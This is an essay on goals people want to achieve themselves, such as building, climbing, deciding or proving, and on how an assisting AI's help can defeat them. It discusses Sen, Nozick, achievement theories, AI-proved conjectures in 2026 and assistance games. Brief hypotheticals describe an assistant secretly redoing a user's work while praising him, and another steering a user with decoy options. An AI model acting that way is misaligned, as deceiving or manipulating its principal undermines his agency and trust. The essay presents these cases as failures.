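# Goals a person must achieve for themselves, and what an assisting AI can do about them

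## Wanting a thing done and wanting to do it

People want to do some things themselves. If someone wants a cupboard, a carpenter, a shop or a robot can provide it, but if they want to build one, none of these can do it for them, because the building is part of what they want. This difference matters for artificial intelligence (AI) systems that act on people's behalf, since a sufficiently able assistant could do the building, writing or deciding on request.

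Suppose Ann needs somewhere to put her plates, and Ben has taken up woodwork and bought some oak. An AI assistant with access to a workshop builds each of them a good cupboard overnight, using Ben's oak for his. Ann has what she wanted. Ben has a cupboard he didn't much need, and he has lost his oak and his winter project. The cupboards are equally well made, and Ben had talked about a cupboard all week, but he wanted to build it himself.

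The person an AI acts for is its principal, a term from economics, where an employer is the principal and an employee the agent. Economists and computer scientists usually represent what a principal wants by a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each possible course of events, with higher numbers for those the person prefers. The number can depend on how a result comes about as well as on the result itself. Ann's function assigns much the same number to every course of events that ends with a good cupboard in her kitchen at the same price. Ben's assigns a high number to those in which he cuts the joints, and a low number to the one in which he wakes up and finds that a machine has cut them.

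Ann has an outcome goal, which is a goal that the existence of a result is enough to meet, whoever brought the result about. Ben has a self-performance goal, a goal whose content includes that the person brings the result about. (The second term is a label of convenience, not an established one.)

People often use the same words for wanting a thing done and wanting to do it. Someone who needs money for the rent will accept it as a gift, but someone who wants to earn her own living will refuse it or accept it grudgingly. A publisher wants a novel for the autumn list, while the novelist wants to write one. A widower may want to decide for himself where to live, and if his children sign the lease on the flat he would have picked, he still hasn't made the decision himself. Mastering a skill can be either kind of goal. Nobody can simply give another person a command of Portuguese, but that has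 more to do with present methods of teaching than with the goal. If a pill could do it, some learners would take it at once because they want to talk to their in-laws, and others would refuse it because they want to learn the language themselves.

Most real goals mix wanting a thing done with wanting to do it. A chemist looking for a treatment for her son's illness might like to find it herself, but she would give that up immediately if somebody else found one first. A self-performance goal can also allow some help. Ben's, for example, did not require him to fell the tree himself.

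### The result, the feeling and the doing

Ben might want to have a cupboard, to feel that he built one, or to actually build one. These wants are easy to confuse because they are usually satisfied together, but a clever assistant can separate them. It could let Ben saw and glue during the day, secretly redo his joints at night, and praise him for the finished piece. Ben would then have a cupboard and feel proud of making it, even though he had made little or none of it.

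In *The Experience Machine*, Robert Nozick (1974) imagined neuropsychologists floating a customer in a tank and stimulating her brain so that she thinks and feels she is writing a great novel. She does not know she is in the tank. If people cared only about how their lives feel from the inside, nobody would have a reason to stay out. Nozick thought we would stay out, and his first explanation was that people want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. He added that people want some experiences only because they already want to do the thing. Ben's pride is likewise pride at having built a cupboard, and he is unlikely to keep it if he finds out about the night shift.

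The number of people who would really refuse the tank is open to dispute, and some may refuse only because they dislike leaving the life they have. But one person who refuses for Nozick's reason is enough to show that the two wants are distinct. These doubts would matter a good deal more if the aim were to refute the theory that only pleasure is good.

Nozick's less famous "result machine" is closer to what an AI assistant does. It produces in the world any result that the person would have produced. Nobody is under an illusion, and the novel really exists. Nozick wrote that the most disturbing thing about all such machines was "their living of our lives for us". If Ben had both devices, he would have a real cupboard in his kitchen and a vivid false memory of making it, but he would still lack what he set out to get. The thought experiment is a weak argument that doing has value of its own,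 because Nozick only asked in a parenthesis why people want to do things and not merely to experience them, and then moved on. But it works well as a way of finding out what somebody wants, and an assistant can take a want into account without first needing a justification for it.

### Sen's terms for getting what one wants

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen drew related distinctions to judge how much power people, especially poor people, have over their own lives. Keleher (2014), in *Sen and Nussbaum*, explains Sen's terms with two examples, one about peace and one about a cake.

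In Sen's terms, a person has realized agency success when their objectives come about, whatever part they played, and instrumental agency success when their objectives come about partly through their own efforts. For example, a person might want the violence to end in two countries. She takes part in the peace process in country A and has no role in the one in country B, and both conflicts end. She has realized agency success in both cases but instrumental agency success only in A.

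Suppose Alex wants a chocolate cake, and Bailey bakes one and gives it to Alex. Bailey may have done so by coincidence, by picking up the wrong cake mix, or even in the hope of wrecking what Bailey took to be Alex's diet. By Sen's definition, each of these is a realized agency success for Alex. Keleher thinks this is a mistake, because an event that a person had no purposive part in bringing about reflects no power of theirs. It may be good for them, and exactly what they wanted, but it is not a success of their agency.

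She is surely right about the word, though it matters little for an outcome goal. Ann's cupboard was not her accomplishment, and she does not mind. The problem cannot arise for a self-performance goal, because such a goal is met only if the person does the thing themselves. If Ben's objective was to build a cupboard, the assistant's overnight work was not a realized agency success for him, because it only produced something that resembled his objective.

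Sen's further idea of effective freedom covers cases that involve neither luck nor taking part. It means getting what one would choose because one would choose it, even when other people control the process. Bailey's cake counts if Bailey baked it because Alex wanted it, but not if Bailey misread the packet. Keleher observes that executors likewise act on a person's wishes when they carry out a dead man's will. A political representative also serves her constituents' effective freedom if she works for peace because they want it. If she does so because she has money in an oil company, they get peace without gaining effective freedom.

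Control freedom is the ability to bring about a goal through one's own actions. For example, a person who wants peace negotiates the cease-fire herself and makes sure that it takes place. Keleher ranks this as the most robust of the four, followed by instrumental agency success, effective freedom and realized agency success. However, acting in person is not quite enough for agency. Keleher describes a voter whom armed supporters of a candidate force to vote for that candidate, though she already intended to. The voter casts the vote she wanted to cast, but she does not act as an agent. Similarly, an assistant that forced Ben into the workshop would have misunderstood him about as badly as one that locked him out.

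Sen denied that more control is always better, although the ranking could suggest it. Keleher gives the example of posting a letter: her life would not improve if she had to choose the van, the airport and the hour of collection. Control over trivial matters is a burden, and it can take away the option of what Sen calls "a peaceful and unbothered life". The philosopher G. A. Cohen accused Sen of an "athletic" picture of people, in which they live well only through their own choice and effort. Pettit (2001), in *Capability and Freedom*, defended Sen by pointing to indirect control. In one of Sen's cases, doctors follow an unconscious patient's known preference against a certain treatment, although they think this lowers the chances of recovery. On Sen's view, the patient has liberty in the matter despite doing nothing.

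Pettit adds a condition that affects both neighbours. A person is free in this indirect way only if their preference is decisive whichever way it goes. If an assistant builds cupboards for everybody it serves, Ann gets what she wants only because it was going to build one anyway. An assistant that follows its principals' preferences will build for Ann and leave Ben's oak alone, because Ben would rather build the cupboard himself than have a machine build it. Effective freedom therefore covers Ben as well as people who are content to let others act, provided that the assistant considers who he wants to build the cupboard and not only whether he wants one. Pettit also argues that a preference which is decisive only by the favour of somebody more powerful does not amount to freedom. By that standard, Ben would not be free if his assistant could take over the job whenever its policy changed.

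Instrumental agency success is of limited use to Ben because it only requires him to play some role in the result. In the peace example, starting a campaign or lobbying politicians is enough. By that measure, typing a request to an assistant may well count as playing a role in producing a cupboard. Ben wants a larger role, and how large depends on what makes a result a person's own.

### Whether a real goal leaves room for a preference about who acts

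An opposing view is that Ben is confused, because a person who really has a goal does not care who achieves it and will welcome any more efficient way of reaching it, including having somebody else do it. On this view, if the result exists and the person is still unhappy, their remaining wish is for a certain state of mind.

This view is right about outcome goals, and it has some moral force. Alkire (2005), in *Subjective Quantitative Studies of Human Agency*, retells Sen's example of a picnicker by a river who has the chance to save a drowning child. A picnicker who minded that a stranger reached the child first would have forgotten that the purpose of the rescue was to save the child. The view also gives people a way to test whether they are honest about their goals. A malaria campaigner who is disappointed by news of a rival's vaccine has learned that she also wanted something other than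 the end of malaria.

But this argument assumes that every goal is a result that can be described without saying who achieves it, which is the point in dispute. A more efficient way to reach a goal must still reach that goal, and paying a guide to stand on the summit is not a way of climbing the mountain oneself. A utility function doesn't favour the impersonal reading either, since it ranks whole courses of events, including who did what. The experience machine thought experiment tests the suggestion that Ben must then be after a state of mind, because it offers him the feeling by itself and he can turn it down.

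A deeper version of the view holds that Ben's preference for building the cupboard himself is arbitrary, because from an impartial standpoint it makes no difference whether he or somebody very like him builds it. The preference may be arbitrary, but people also prefer to bring up their own children, and an assistant that treated this as an error to correct would not be serving them. The argument might give Ben a reason to set his preference aside when other people badly need the cupboard, but it gives the assistant no reason to suppose that he lacks the preference.

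### Two designs for an assistant

What an assisting AI does about such goals depends on what its designers have it aim at. Alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as people want them to, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) calls the dominant approach to it "preferentist". Under this approach, a system that serves one person should act to maximise the satisfaction of that person's preferences, which a utility or reward function can represent. The first design therefore copies the person's utility function into the machine.

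*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) points out that a robot can learn that people want coffee by watching them in the morning, but "we don't want the robot to want coffee!" Carelessly copying Ben's goal would be worse, because the AI would try to build a cupboard itself and compete with Ben for the same oak. The paper instead gives the robot a fixed objective, to optimise reward for the human, and lets it learn the human's reward function along the way. Such an AI ranks courses of events as Ben does, with "Ben builds it" wherever Ben would say "I build it".

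Even then, a designer can leave Ben out without noticing. In an example that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use, a human and a robot make office supplies. The human can make two items, the robot can make ninety of one kind or fifty of each, and the reward is a weighted count of paperclips and staples. This is a pure outcome goal, because the count doesn't depend on who made what. The human makes so few items that they matter mainly as a sign of which kind she prefers. This is a feature of the example, since the framework's general definition allows the reward to depend on what each of them does. But if the designer does put "Ben builds it" into the function, it is unclear what the AI should do, because no action of the AI's can be Ben's building.

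The second design aims to make Ben's life go well for Ben, whatever his own utility function ranks highest. Sen insisted that a person's well-being differs from what the person wants to achieve. Agency freedom, as Alkire quotes him, is freedom to achieve whatever a person, as a responsible agent, decides to achieve, while well-being concerns the person's own state. The picnicker who dives in after the child does something she thinks well worth doing, but she comes out cold, wet and worried, with her lunch unfinished. If the AI could not reach the child itself, under the first design it would help her into the water, while under the second it would have at least some reason to keep her on the bank.

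Keleher gives a milder example. Bailey makes tiramisu for Alex, wrongly believing that Alex would choose it over chocolate cake, and Alex enjoys it more than they would have enjoyed the cake. Alex's well-being has increased, but their agency has not. An AI that pursued welfare would count this as a success, and next time might serve tiramisu knowing that Alex would choose the cake.

How the AI should treat Ben's project then depends largely on what welfare consists of. If welfare is pleasant feeling, the secret repairs to his joints are hard to fault as long as he never finds out. If it includes real achievement, the AI has a reason to leave the woodwork to him. But it then has the same reason to leave Ann's to her, because she might also be better off for having built something, even though she only wanted a place for her plates. We therefore have to check both whether the second design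 would leave Ben the work he wants and whether it would press unwanted work on Ann.

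## What makes a result one's own, and how help can take that away

How large a part must Ben play before the cupboard counts as his? Philosophers have mostly approached this question through the idea of achievement. By an achievement they mean a result that counts as someone's own success, which on most accounts means that it took effort and skill and was not luck. Some self-performance goals don't aim at an achievement. A father who wants to read his daughter her bedtime story can't meet that goal with a recording, but most people wouldn't call reading the story an achievement. For things that are hard to do, such as building a cupboard or finding a proof, theories of achievement are the best guide to what help can take away.

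### Four ways up a mountain

Suppose Dora wants to climb a high, difficult mountain. She could use a map, hire a guide, carry bottled oxygen, or fly to the summit by helicopter. Each would get her to the same spot, so if she only wanted to be there, she should take the helicopter.

Many accounts of achievement start from the one in Gwen Bradford's book *Achievement* (2015). Scripter (2024), in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, reduces it to two conditions, difficulty and "competent causation". Bradford understands difficulty as effort, so the same thing can be difficult for one person and easy for another. A person causes a result competently if she understands well enough how her actions bring it about. A walker who reaches a summit in fog, thinking she is on the road to the village, has worked hard and caused her own arrival, but not competently. On this account, the result doesn't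 need to have any worth, so a person can achieve something that is of no use to anyone.

The map reduces the difficulty a little and adds to Dora's competence, because she now knows why she should turn left at the pass. The oxygen reduces her effort without changing her understanding. Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay used it on Everest in 1953, and people still say they climbed the mountain, although Reinhold Messner and Peter Habeler did something harder when they went up without it in 1978. The helicopter removes both the effort and the competence. The French pilot Didier Delsalle achieved something remarkable when he landed one on top of Everest in 2005, but a passenger would have had no share in that achievement.

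It is harder to say how much of the climb is Dora's when she has a guide. If he picks the route, fixes the ropes and sets the pace, she still does nearly all of her own climbing, but most of the understanding is his. If she could explain why they waited below the ridge until four in the morning, she shares some of the competence. If she only put her feet where he told her to, she showed endurance, but the mountaineering skill was his.

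The philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm (2021), writing about automation at work, use four conditions: the value of the result, the person's causal contribution to it, the cost of her commitment, and whether she acted voluntarily. They weigh these together rather than requiring that each be met. The contribution must be significant and must not depend on luck, which rules out the helicopter passenger and the lottery winner, even though the lottery winner caused her own fortune by buying the ticket. Cost includes more than effort. A professional runner may suffer less in a marathon than an amateur does, but Danaher and Nyholm can explain why her race is no smaller an achievement, because they count her years of training as part of the cost. Bradford's account, which emphasizes effort, has more trouble with people who have become so good at something that it no longer strains them.

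The cost condition has its own problem, because Dora might spend her life savings on the helicopter. Danaher and Nyholm answer that arbitrary costs do not count, and that finding a less costly way to do something can itself be an achievement. That seems right, but it means we have to ask whether the cost went into the climbing, so cost is no longer an independent test. Their other two conditions, value and voluntariness, help Dora less. The value of standing on the summit is the same by all four routes. They also concede that a person who runs a marathon at gunpoint has still achieved something, so the climb would still be Dora's achievement if a domineering father had forced her to make it.

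Neither account settles how much help is too much, and I doubt that any account could, because people climb the same mountain for different reasons. If Dora wanted to find out how her body copes with thin air, the oxygen defeats her purpose and the map does no harm. If she wanted to find her own way up, the reverse is true. An assistant can use the theory to work out which questions to ask about a piece of help, but only Dora can answer them.

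### How help defeats the goal

Help takes a result away most directly when the AI does the whole job, as it did with Ben's cupboard. If Ben asked for the cupboard, his request caused it. The result wasn't luck either, because a good assistant is reliable. He even understands, roughly, how his action leads to the result, since he knows that asking for a cupboard gets him one. But he clearly did nothing difficult, and so made no significant contribution. Scripter gives the example of a "Miracle Healer" who cures every illness with a tap of her finger. She saves many people, but it is hard to call any of the cures an achievement.

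Help can also leave a person busy while taking over the part that needed skill. Suppose the assistant delivers Ben's oak precisely cut, with numbered pegs and a voice telling him which comes next. He hammers and sands for a whole weekend, but the understanding of how the boards become a cupboard is all in the machine, so the help breaks competent causation. It may also leave him with the wrong kind of difficulty. Scripter cites the philosopher Sukaina Hirji, who argues against Bradford that an achievement can draw on capacities such as creativity as well as on persistence. Which part of a job needs the skill that matters depends on the goal. A novelist loses nothing by dictating to a typist, but a calligrapher has to form the letters by hand.

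A guarantee is harder to assess. Suppose a helicopter follows Dora up the mountain and will carry her to the top if she gives up. Without the helicopter, her chance of reaching the summit might be 0.3 if she tries and 0 if she stays in her tent, so trying adds 0.3. With it, she is certain to reach the summit either way, so trying adds nothing. But her chance of climbing to the summit is still roughly 0.3 if she tries and 0 if she does not. If she climbs it without using the helicopter, she has met both of Bradford's conditions, and it would be odd to say that she had not climbed the mountain.

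So a backstop, meaning help that the assistant gives only if the person fails, does not by itself stop the person from doing something themselves. But it does defeat the goal of someone who wanted the outcome to depend on them. Suppose a woman runs a marathon to raise money to save the village school, then learns that a donor had already promised to cover any shortfall. She still ran the marathon, but she did not save the school, because her contribution fails the condition of significance. Sebastian Knell and Markus Rüther, whom Scripter quotes, use the term "striving gap" for a related loss, in which a person can no longer rationally intend to bring about a valuable result because machines will produce it anyway.

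A more thorough guarantee would cover Ben's work on the cupboard as well as the cupboard itself. If an assistant steadied his chisel whenever it was about to slip, he would be sure to "build" a good one, but his skill would make no difference, whether or not he knew about the help. A climbing rope is different because it keeps a fall from killing Dora but doesn't help her climb.

Finally, an assistant can defeat some goals just by telling the person something. If it gives someone the answer to the last clue in her crossword, she can never solve that clue herself. The help breaks the difficulty condition by removing the ignorance that made the effort possible. Ben can buy more oak, and the helicopter passenger can come back next summer with boots, but nobody can decide to forget an answer. Even a hint can spoil part of a puzzle. A chess player who hears that a position contains a forced win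 has lost something even if she has not heard the moves, because without the hint she might never have looked for one. Telling is therefore the riskiest form of help for a machine that ordinarily answers questions.

### Why a saw does no harm

Ben does not mind using a saw, because he formed his goal with saws in mind and building a cupboard ordinarily means using tools. More importantly, the result still depends on his skill, and if he cuts badly he gets a bad joint. One can ask of any tool whether the result would have been worse if the person had performed worse. With the self-steadying chisel, it would not have been.

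The test has a limit, because with some tools the result depends on a skill other than the one the person wanted to use. Someone who gives an image generator better instructions gets a better picture, so she has done something, but if she wanted to paint, she still hasn't painted.

A lesson gives Ben understanding that he then uses to make a good joint himself, so on Bradford's account the teacher has added to his competence. She has also made the next joint easier for him, but the hours he spent learning count as part of the effort, as in the case of the professional runner. A general remark about how wood shrinks helps Ben with every cupboard he makes, but if it gives away the solution to the exercise he is working on, he can no longer find it for himself.

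A letter from an economist to Scripter gives a good example of relief from drudgery. Thirty or forty years ago, empirical work in economics required a lot of difficult calculation and programming. Statistical software now does most of it, and economists spend the time designing better models. Scripter calls this an "achievement swap", in which a machine takes over one task and frees the person for others that offer achievements of their own. The work the software took over was difficult and needed skill, so by Bradford's conditions economists did lose something. They seem to have been glad to lose it, because doing the arithmetic was never their goal.

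Whether a task is drudgery therefore depends on the person. One woodworker would hand all his sanding to a machine, while another took up woodwork for the sanding, which is the only quiet hour in his day. An assistant that took over the second man's sanding would repeat the mistake it made with the oak.

### Achievement gaps at work

Danaher and Nyholm designed their four conditions for an argument about employment. They hold that automation opens "achievement gaps", where people can no longer achieve something in their working lives that they once could. The gap is obvious when a machine takes over an entire job, but they are more interested in jobs that survive in a changed form. Some workers supervise the machines. Others maintain them, and Danaher and Nyholm compare these workers to a touring musician's road crew, who are indispensable but do not perform the music. A third group follow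 a machine's instructions, like a warehouse worker who walks a route generated by an algorithm.

According to Danaher and Nyholm, automation tends to weaken three of the four conditions. The tasks left to people produce less valuable results and require less commitment, and the machine breaks the causal connection between the worker and the product. Automation has little effect on the fourth condition, voluntariness, partly because few people work from free choice anyway. As one remedy, they consider a furniture factory where machines make the tables and chairs and workers then carve decorations on them. They think this might suit both the workers and the customers, though for somebody like Ben it would be a consolation at most.

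They also describe achievement gaps as the counterpart of "responsibility gaps", cases in which a machine does harm and nobody can fairly be blamed. According to Scripter, Daniel Tigard disputes this, arguing that the two problems have different structures, although he grants that automation can bring "missed opportunities to achieve something in the workplace". The comparison does look strained. The family of a pedestrian killed by a driverless car are owed an answer that nobody can give, whereas nobody is waiting for an explanation when a machine makes a chair and no worker can claim the praise. Even if Tigard is right, workers can still lose the chance to achieve something.

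In his own reply, Scripter accepts the weak version of the thesis, that automation will open some achievement gaps. The strong version is that people will have fewer opportunities for achievement at work on balance. This requires automation to destroy more such opportunities than it creates, and he finds no argument for that in Danaher and Nyholm. He argues against it by pointing to achievement swaps and to "achievement spread", in which a machine takes over a subordinate task and so lets less skilled people do better at the main one. For example, a program that recognises cancers might remove a few specialists' advantage, but it would let many ordinary doctors save patients they would otherwise have lost. He does not claim that the gains will outweigh the losses, which he regards as an empirical question.

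The case for achievement spread is weaker than the case for swaps. Scripter counts the extra cures as the doctors' achievements because they produce something of value that would not otherwise have existed. But the program accounts for the difference, not any new competence in the doctor. Scripter sees the danger and agrees that if a company sold the Miracle Healer's touch to everybody, healing might no longer be an achievement. He replies that real medicine contains many difficult tasks besides diagnosis. That is true at present, but it makes his argument depend on how many of those tasks doctors still do themselves. A doctor who wants her patients to recover will not care whether the cures count as her achievements, and she should not, because hers is an outcome goal.

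For an assistant with one principal, the weak version of the thesis already matters. New opportunities don't help Ben if they go to other people or if he doesn't want them. Scripter moves some way in this direction in a later paper, *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?* (2026), which considers the common reply that people who lose their work can find meaning in family, sport or hobbies. He answers that people's projects grow out of their histories, so a rich supply of alternatives may be of little use to someone who has spent decades becoming good at one thing. The paper is about unemployment, but the point applies equally to someone whose assistant has quickly finished her life's work for her.

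Scripter also doubts that the warehouse worker has suffered an achievement gap, because choosing a route between the shelves was never much of an achievement and the work is still physically hard. Studies of Amazon's warehouses report that workers follow a scanner all day while managers use the same scanner to track their speed, and one worker told researchers that "you don't need to think". Scripter calls the loss an "autonomy gap" instead, because the technology has reduced the worker's control over what she does. He warns that an employer who mistook it for a lack of achievement might respond with prizes for the fastest picker.

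### Deciding for oneself

People want to make many decisions themselves, but the conditions for achievement do not fit this goal very well. A decision does not have to be difficult to be one's own. If the widower in the earlier example sees a flat by the harbour, likes it and takes it within five minutes, he has decided where to live as fully as if he had agonised for a year. The decision does not have to be skilful either, since people make bad decisions of their own all the time.

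In his lecture *The Significance of Choice* (1988), T. M. Scanlon gave three reasons why people want what happens to them to depend on their choices. The first is predictive. When I order from a menu, my choice is a good indication of what I will enjoy, though perhaps not if I recognise none of the dishes. He called the second demonstrative. A man wants to choose his wife's anniversary present himself, even though she would choose better, because the present then expresses what he feels and thinks about her. The third is symbolic. Where adults normally choose their own careers and spouses, having somebody else choose for them marks them as incompetent or as less than equals.

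A capable AI affects these three reasons for choosing very differently. Scanlon treated the predictive value of choice as conditional, and it shrinks as the assistant gets better at predicting what its principal will like. If an assistant orders dinner more successfully than I do, I no longer have that reason to choose for myself. The demonstrative reason remains, because a present selected by a machine reflects the machine's estimate of one's wife, not one's own. The symbolic reason remains too. If an assistant overrode the widower because it had correctly predicted that he would be happier inland, it would be treating him as a ward. Designers who think of choice only as a source of data about preferences are considering only the reason that their own product is likely to weaken.

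In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz described the autonomous person as "part author" of his own life, someone who shapes it through successive decisions. He is only part author because no one chooses his parents or the century he is born in, and other people influence nearly everything. Raz thought autonomy requires certain mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation. He illustrated the need for options with two examples. A man trapped in a pit has enough food but can decide only such things as when to eat it and whether to scratch his ear. A woman shares a small island with a fierce animal that hunts her, so all her decisions are about survival.

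Many people spend much of the day on forms, bills and deadlines. An AI that handles these gives them more room to make decisions that matter. But if it also settled every important question and left them only trivial choices, such as the colour of their curtains, they would have little control over their own lives, however comfortable they were.

Advice does not usually take a decision away from the person making it. A crossword solver who hears the answer has nothing left to solve, but a widower choosing where to live can be told to take the flat by the harbour, and why, and still have to make up his mind, because the advice does not commit him to anything. For the same reason, an assistant can tell him a great deal about the rents, the damp and the distance to his grandchildren. But someone wondering whether to end her marriage may want to reach her own view before she hears anyone else's,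 and an unrequested opinion would spoil that for her much as hearing the answer spoils a crossword.

By giving advice, an assistant can also end up making the decision without anyone saying so. If four hundred flats are on the market and the assistant shows the widower three, it has made most of the choice, and he may never learn that one of the others was by the harbour. If he takes whatever it recommends, his only decision is to hand the choice over, which may be sensible for car insurance. Raz's condition of independence sets a firmer limit because it rules out manipulation. An assistant that shows him the flat it favours next to two dreadful ones has manipulated him, even though he could have refused and signed the lease himself.

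### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematicians have recently had to think about this seriously. During the summer of 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026), AI models were proving decades-old conjectures nearly every week. On September 8, OpenAI announced that its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. It is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. A solution to another of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, followed on November 20. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic who had worked with its model Claude, posted a four-page announcement and 17 million lines of Lean, a language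 in which a computer can check a proof.

Before either result, Tao (2026) had proposed in *Mathematics in the age of AI* that mathematicians stop debating whether such machines would arrive and ask what their research was for. Three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, Tao (2026), in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, published a declaration that answered this question, by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. They wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal, conceptual understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a reliable sign of progress towards that goal, because nobody could do it without new ideas, and other mathematicians would then spend years simplifying those ideas until students could learn them. A machine that quickly produces true-or-false verdicts solves problems without giving mathematicians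 that understanding. More than 7,000 people signed the declaration within a week (Proofs and Prompts, *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”*, 2026).

In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) explain how an answer can fail to bring understanding. A logical proof is a chain of valid steps that a machine can check. An intelligible proof gives people ideas they can grasp, pass on and use elsewhere. The two used to come together, because nobody could construct an enormous logical proof without first having some of the ideas. AI can produce a logical proof without an intelligible one. The Lean version of the Navier–Stokes proof makes the result certain, and OpenAI published an informal manuscript with it. In September, De Toffoli and Duede thought it unclear whether these texts gave mathematicians the understanding they look for in a proof. They concluded that OpenAI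 had supplied an answer but not yet a solution.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied in Proofs and Prompts, a website for mathematicians' essays, that what counts as understanding has always changed. The classification of finite simple groups runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can absorb, and he expects villages of mathematicians to interpret what AI systems produce in the same way. This is a fair answer about collective understanding, but the arrangement he describes resembles the road crew. The medalists say that AI-conceived ideas need willing mathematicians to look after them, and some of those mathematicians would prefer to have come up with the ideas themselves.

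Understanding is an unusual goal because nobody can do it for me, just as nobody can know Portuguese for me, yet I may not mind who made the discovery I come to understand. So if understanding were the whole aim, an AI that published clear proofs would take nothing from mathematicians and give them a great deal. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, doubts that it is the whole aim. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (2026), he describes a spectrum. At one end, mathematicians solve problems in order to understand, and at the other they seek understanding in order to solve problems. He did not want to tell a large fraction of his colleagues, himself included, that they have the wrong temperament. He is the better guide to what AI can take from people here, because mathematicians at the problem-solving end value solving for its own sake, and a readable proof does not make up for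 losing it.

The argument over authorship is partly about credit. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement immediately set off a controversy over authorship, and the medalists complained that companies often announce AI solutions too hastily to cite others' earlier work. Conventions about names decide who gets credit and who must answer for mistakes, but not who found the proof. If a journal printed only the human's name over a proof that Claude had found, she would get the credit without having found it.

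Credit for a result can differ greatly from what a person achieved. In *Evaluating mathematical merit*, Guo (2026) proposes subtracting from a paper's human contribution everything that standard AI tools can reproduce, even where a person did it by hand. This is a defensible rule for a journal that wants to know what a researcher has added, but it would not work as an account of achievement, because a climber would get no credit for any mountain that a helicopter can reach. Guo also demands that authors disclose what the tools did, such as searching for counterexamples or repairing a proof. That disclosure is more useful to a person with a self-performance goal, because it shows her which parts she did herself.

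### After the proof is out

Suppose Edith has spent ten years trying to prove a conjecture, and then an AI publishes a proof. Setting aside prizes, jobs and her standing among her colleagues, what has she lost?

If she wanted to know whether the conjecture was true, she has lost nothing, and she knows ten or twenty years sooner than she might have. If she wanted to understand why it is true, whether she has lost anything depends on the proof. She would learn little from seventeen million lines of Lean, and she can still look for an intelligible argument herself. At the California Institute of Technology, students had planned an event at which teams would use AI to try to solve open problems, and several thousand people signed a letter against it. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly dispatch on mathematics and AI, reports that the two sides agreed in September to look for new proofs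 of old results instead. One of the organisers has been collecting long, hard-to-understand proofs, including one of more than 250 pages that fills an entire journal issue from 1963.

If Edith wanted to be the person who settled the question, she never can be now. That wish need not be vanity, since she may have wanted her ten years to make a difference to what people know, as the marathon runner wanted hers to make a difference to the school. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, quoted in Quanta Magazine, does not expect "ever again [to] prove a theorem because I'm actually needed to prove it". Something similar happened to Gowers, whose group at Cambridge was trying to get computers to prove interesting theorems by studying how humans do it. Language models learned to prove them without any such insight. He writes that one of the group's main motivations has disappeared, though he still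 finds the question of how humans do it very interesting. Much the same would have happened to Edith if a colleague in Lyon had settled her question first. Mathematicians have always faced that risk, but AI makes it happen more often and to more people at once.

If she simply wanted to find a proof, the existence of another one does not stop her. When he was about eleven, Gowers tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no two positive whole-number cubes add up to a cube, and likewise for every higher power. He began with cubes, unaware that Euler had dealt with them more than two centuries before. He took the differences between neighbours in the sequence 1, 8, 27, 64, 125, which are 7, 19, 37 and 61, then the differences between those, 12, 18 and 24, and noticed that they rise in equal steps of 6. He found by experiment that repeatedly taking differences of *n*th powers always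 leads to a constant sequence of *n*!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *n*. He did not prove Fermat's theorem, but he had found the rule about differences himself, although mathematicians had known it for centuries. Finding it helped him understand the topic better when his teachers reached it.

He could do this because nobody had told him. Edith, however, knows that the conjecture is true, so she will no longer spend her mornings looking for a counterexample, which removes part of the difficulty. If she has read the abstract, she may also know which branch of mathematics the proof uses. The less she has seen of the rest of the proof, the more of her goal remains. A mathematician quoted in the University of Edinburgh's account of a declaration on AI and mathematics says that he ponders his ideas without AI and avoids reading AI-generated text as best he can. This makes his assistant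 less likely to give away a key step, though a colleague still might.

In *AI and Mathematics* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician András Juhász argues that we should preserve people's ability to explore mathematics, not unsolved problems. He is right that other people have a claim on the answer, and Edith could hardly ask the world to go without a theorem so that she could have the pleasure of finding it. But she wanted to prove this particular conjecture, not only to keep a general ability to explore. She can still look for a different proof, as Atle Selberg and Paul Erdős did in the 1940s for a theorem about prime numbers that others had proved in 1896. For that purpose, an unreadable proof is the best kind the AI could have published. A clear one, which De Toffoli and Duede ask for and most mathematicians would prefer, would give her the understanding she lacked but leave her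 less to find.

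## How such a goal enters a utility function, and what the AI can still do

A utility function can represent Ben's wish to build the cupboard himself, because it ranks whole courses of events. But engineers usually give a machine a reward function instead, which scores what happens step by step, and many reward functions leave out who did the work.

### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed a model that researchers now usually call an assistance game. In it, a human and an AI share one reward function, but only the human knows it at the start.

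The game has a set of possible states of the world, written s, and a set of actions for each player, written aH for the human and aR for the robot. A transition rule gives the probability of each next state, based on the current state and both actions. θ represents what the human wants as one or more numbers, and it stays fixed throughout the game. The reward, R(s, aH, aR; θ), is a number that depends on the state, both actions and θ. A discount factor makes later rewards count for less.

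The game begins with a randomly drawn first state and value of θ. The human sees θ, while the robot knows only how likely each value was. At each step, both players see the state and choose an action. They earn the same reward, each sees what the other did, and the world moves to its next state. The robot treats the human's actions as evidence about θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot can play optimally by tracking only the current state and its probabilities for the possible values of θ.

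Because the human and the robot share the reward, the human has a reason to act in ways that show the robot what she values. In the office-supplies example, θ is the value of a paperclip and 1 − θ the value of a staple. A human whose θ is 0.49 earns 1.02 by making two staples and 1.00 by making one of each. But if she makes two staples, the robot will conclude that she much prefers staples and make ninety of them, which are worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, it will make fifty of both, which are worth 50, so she gains 4.1 from the robot's work after giving up 0.02 on her own.

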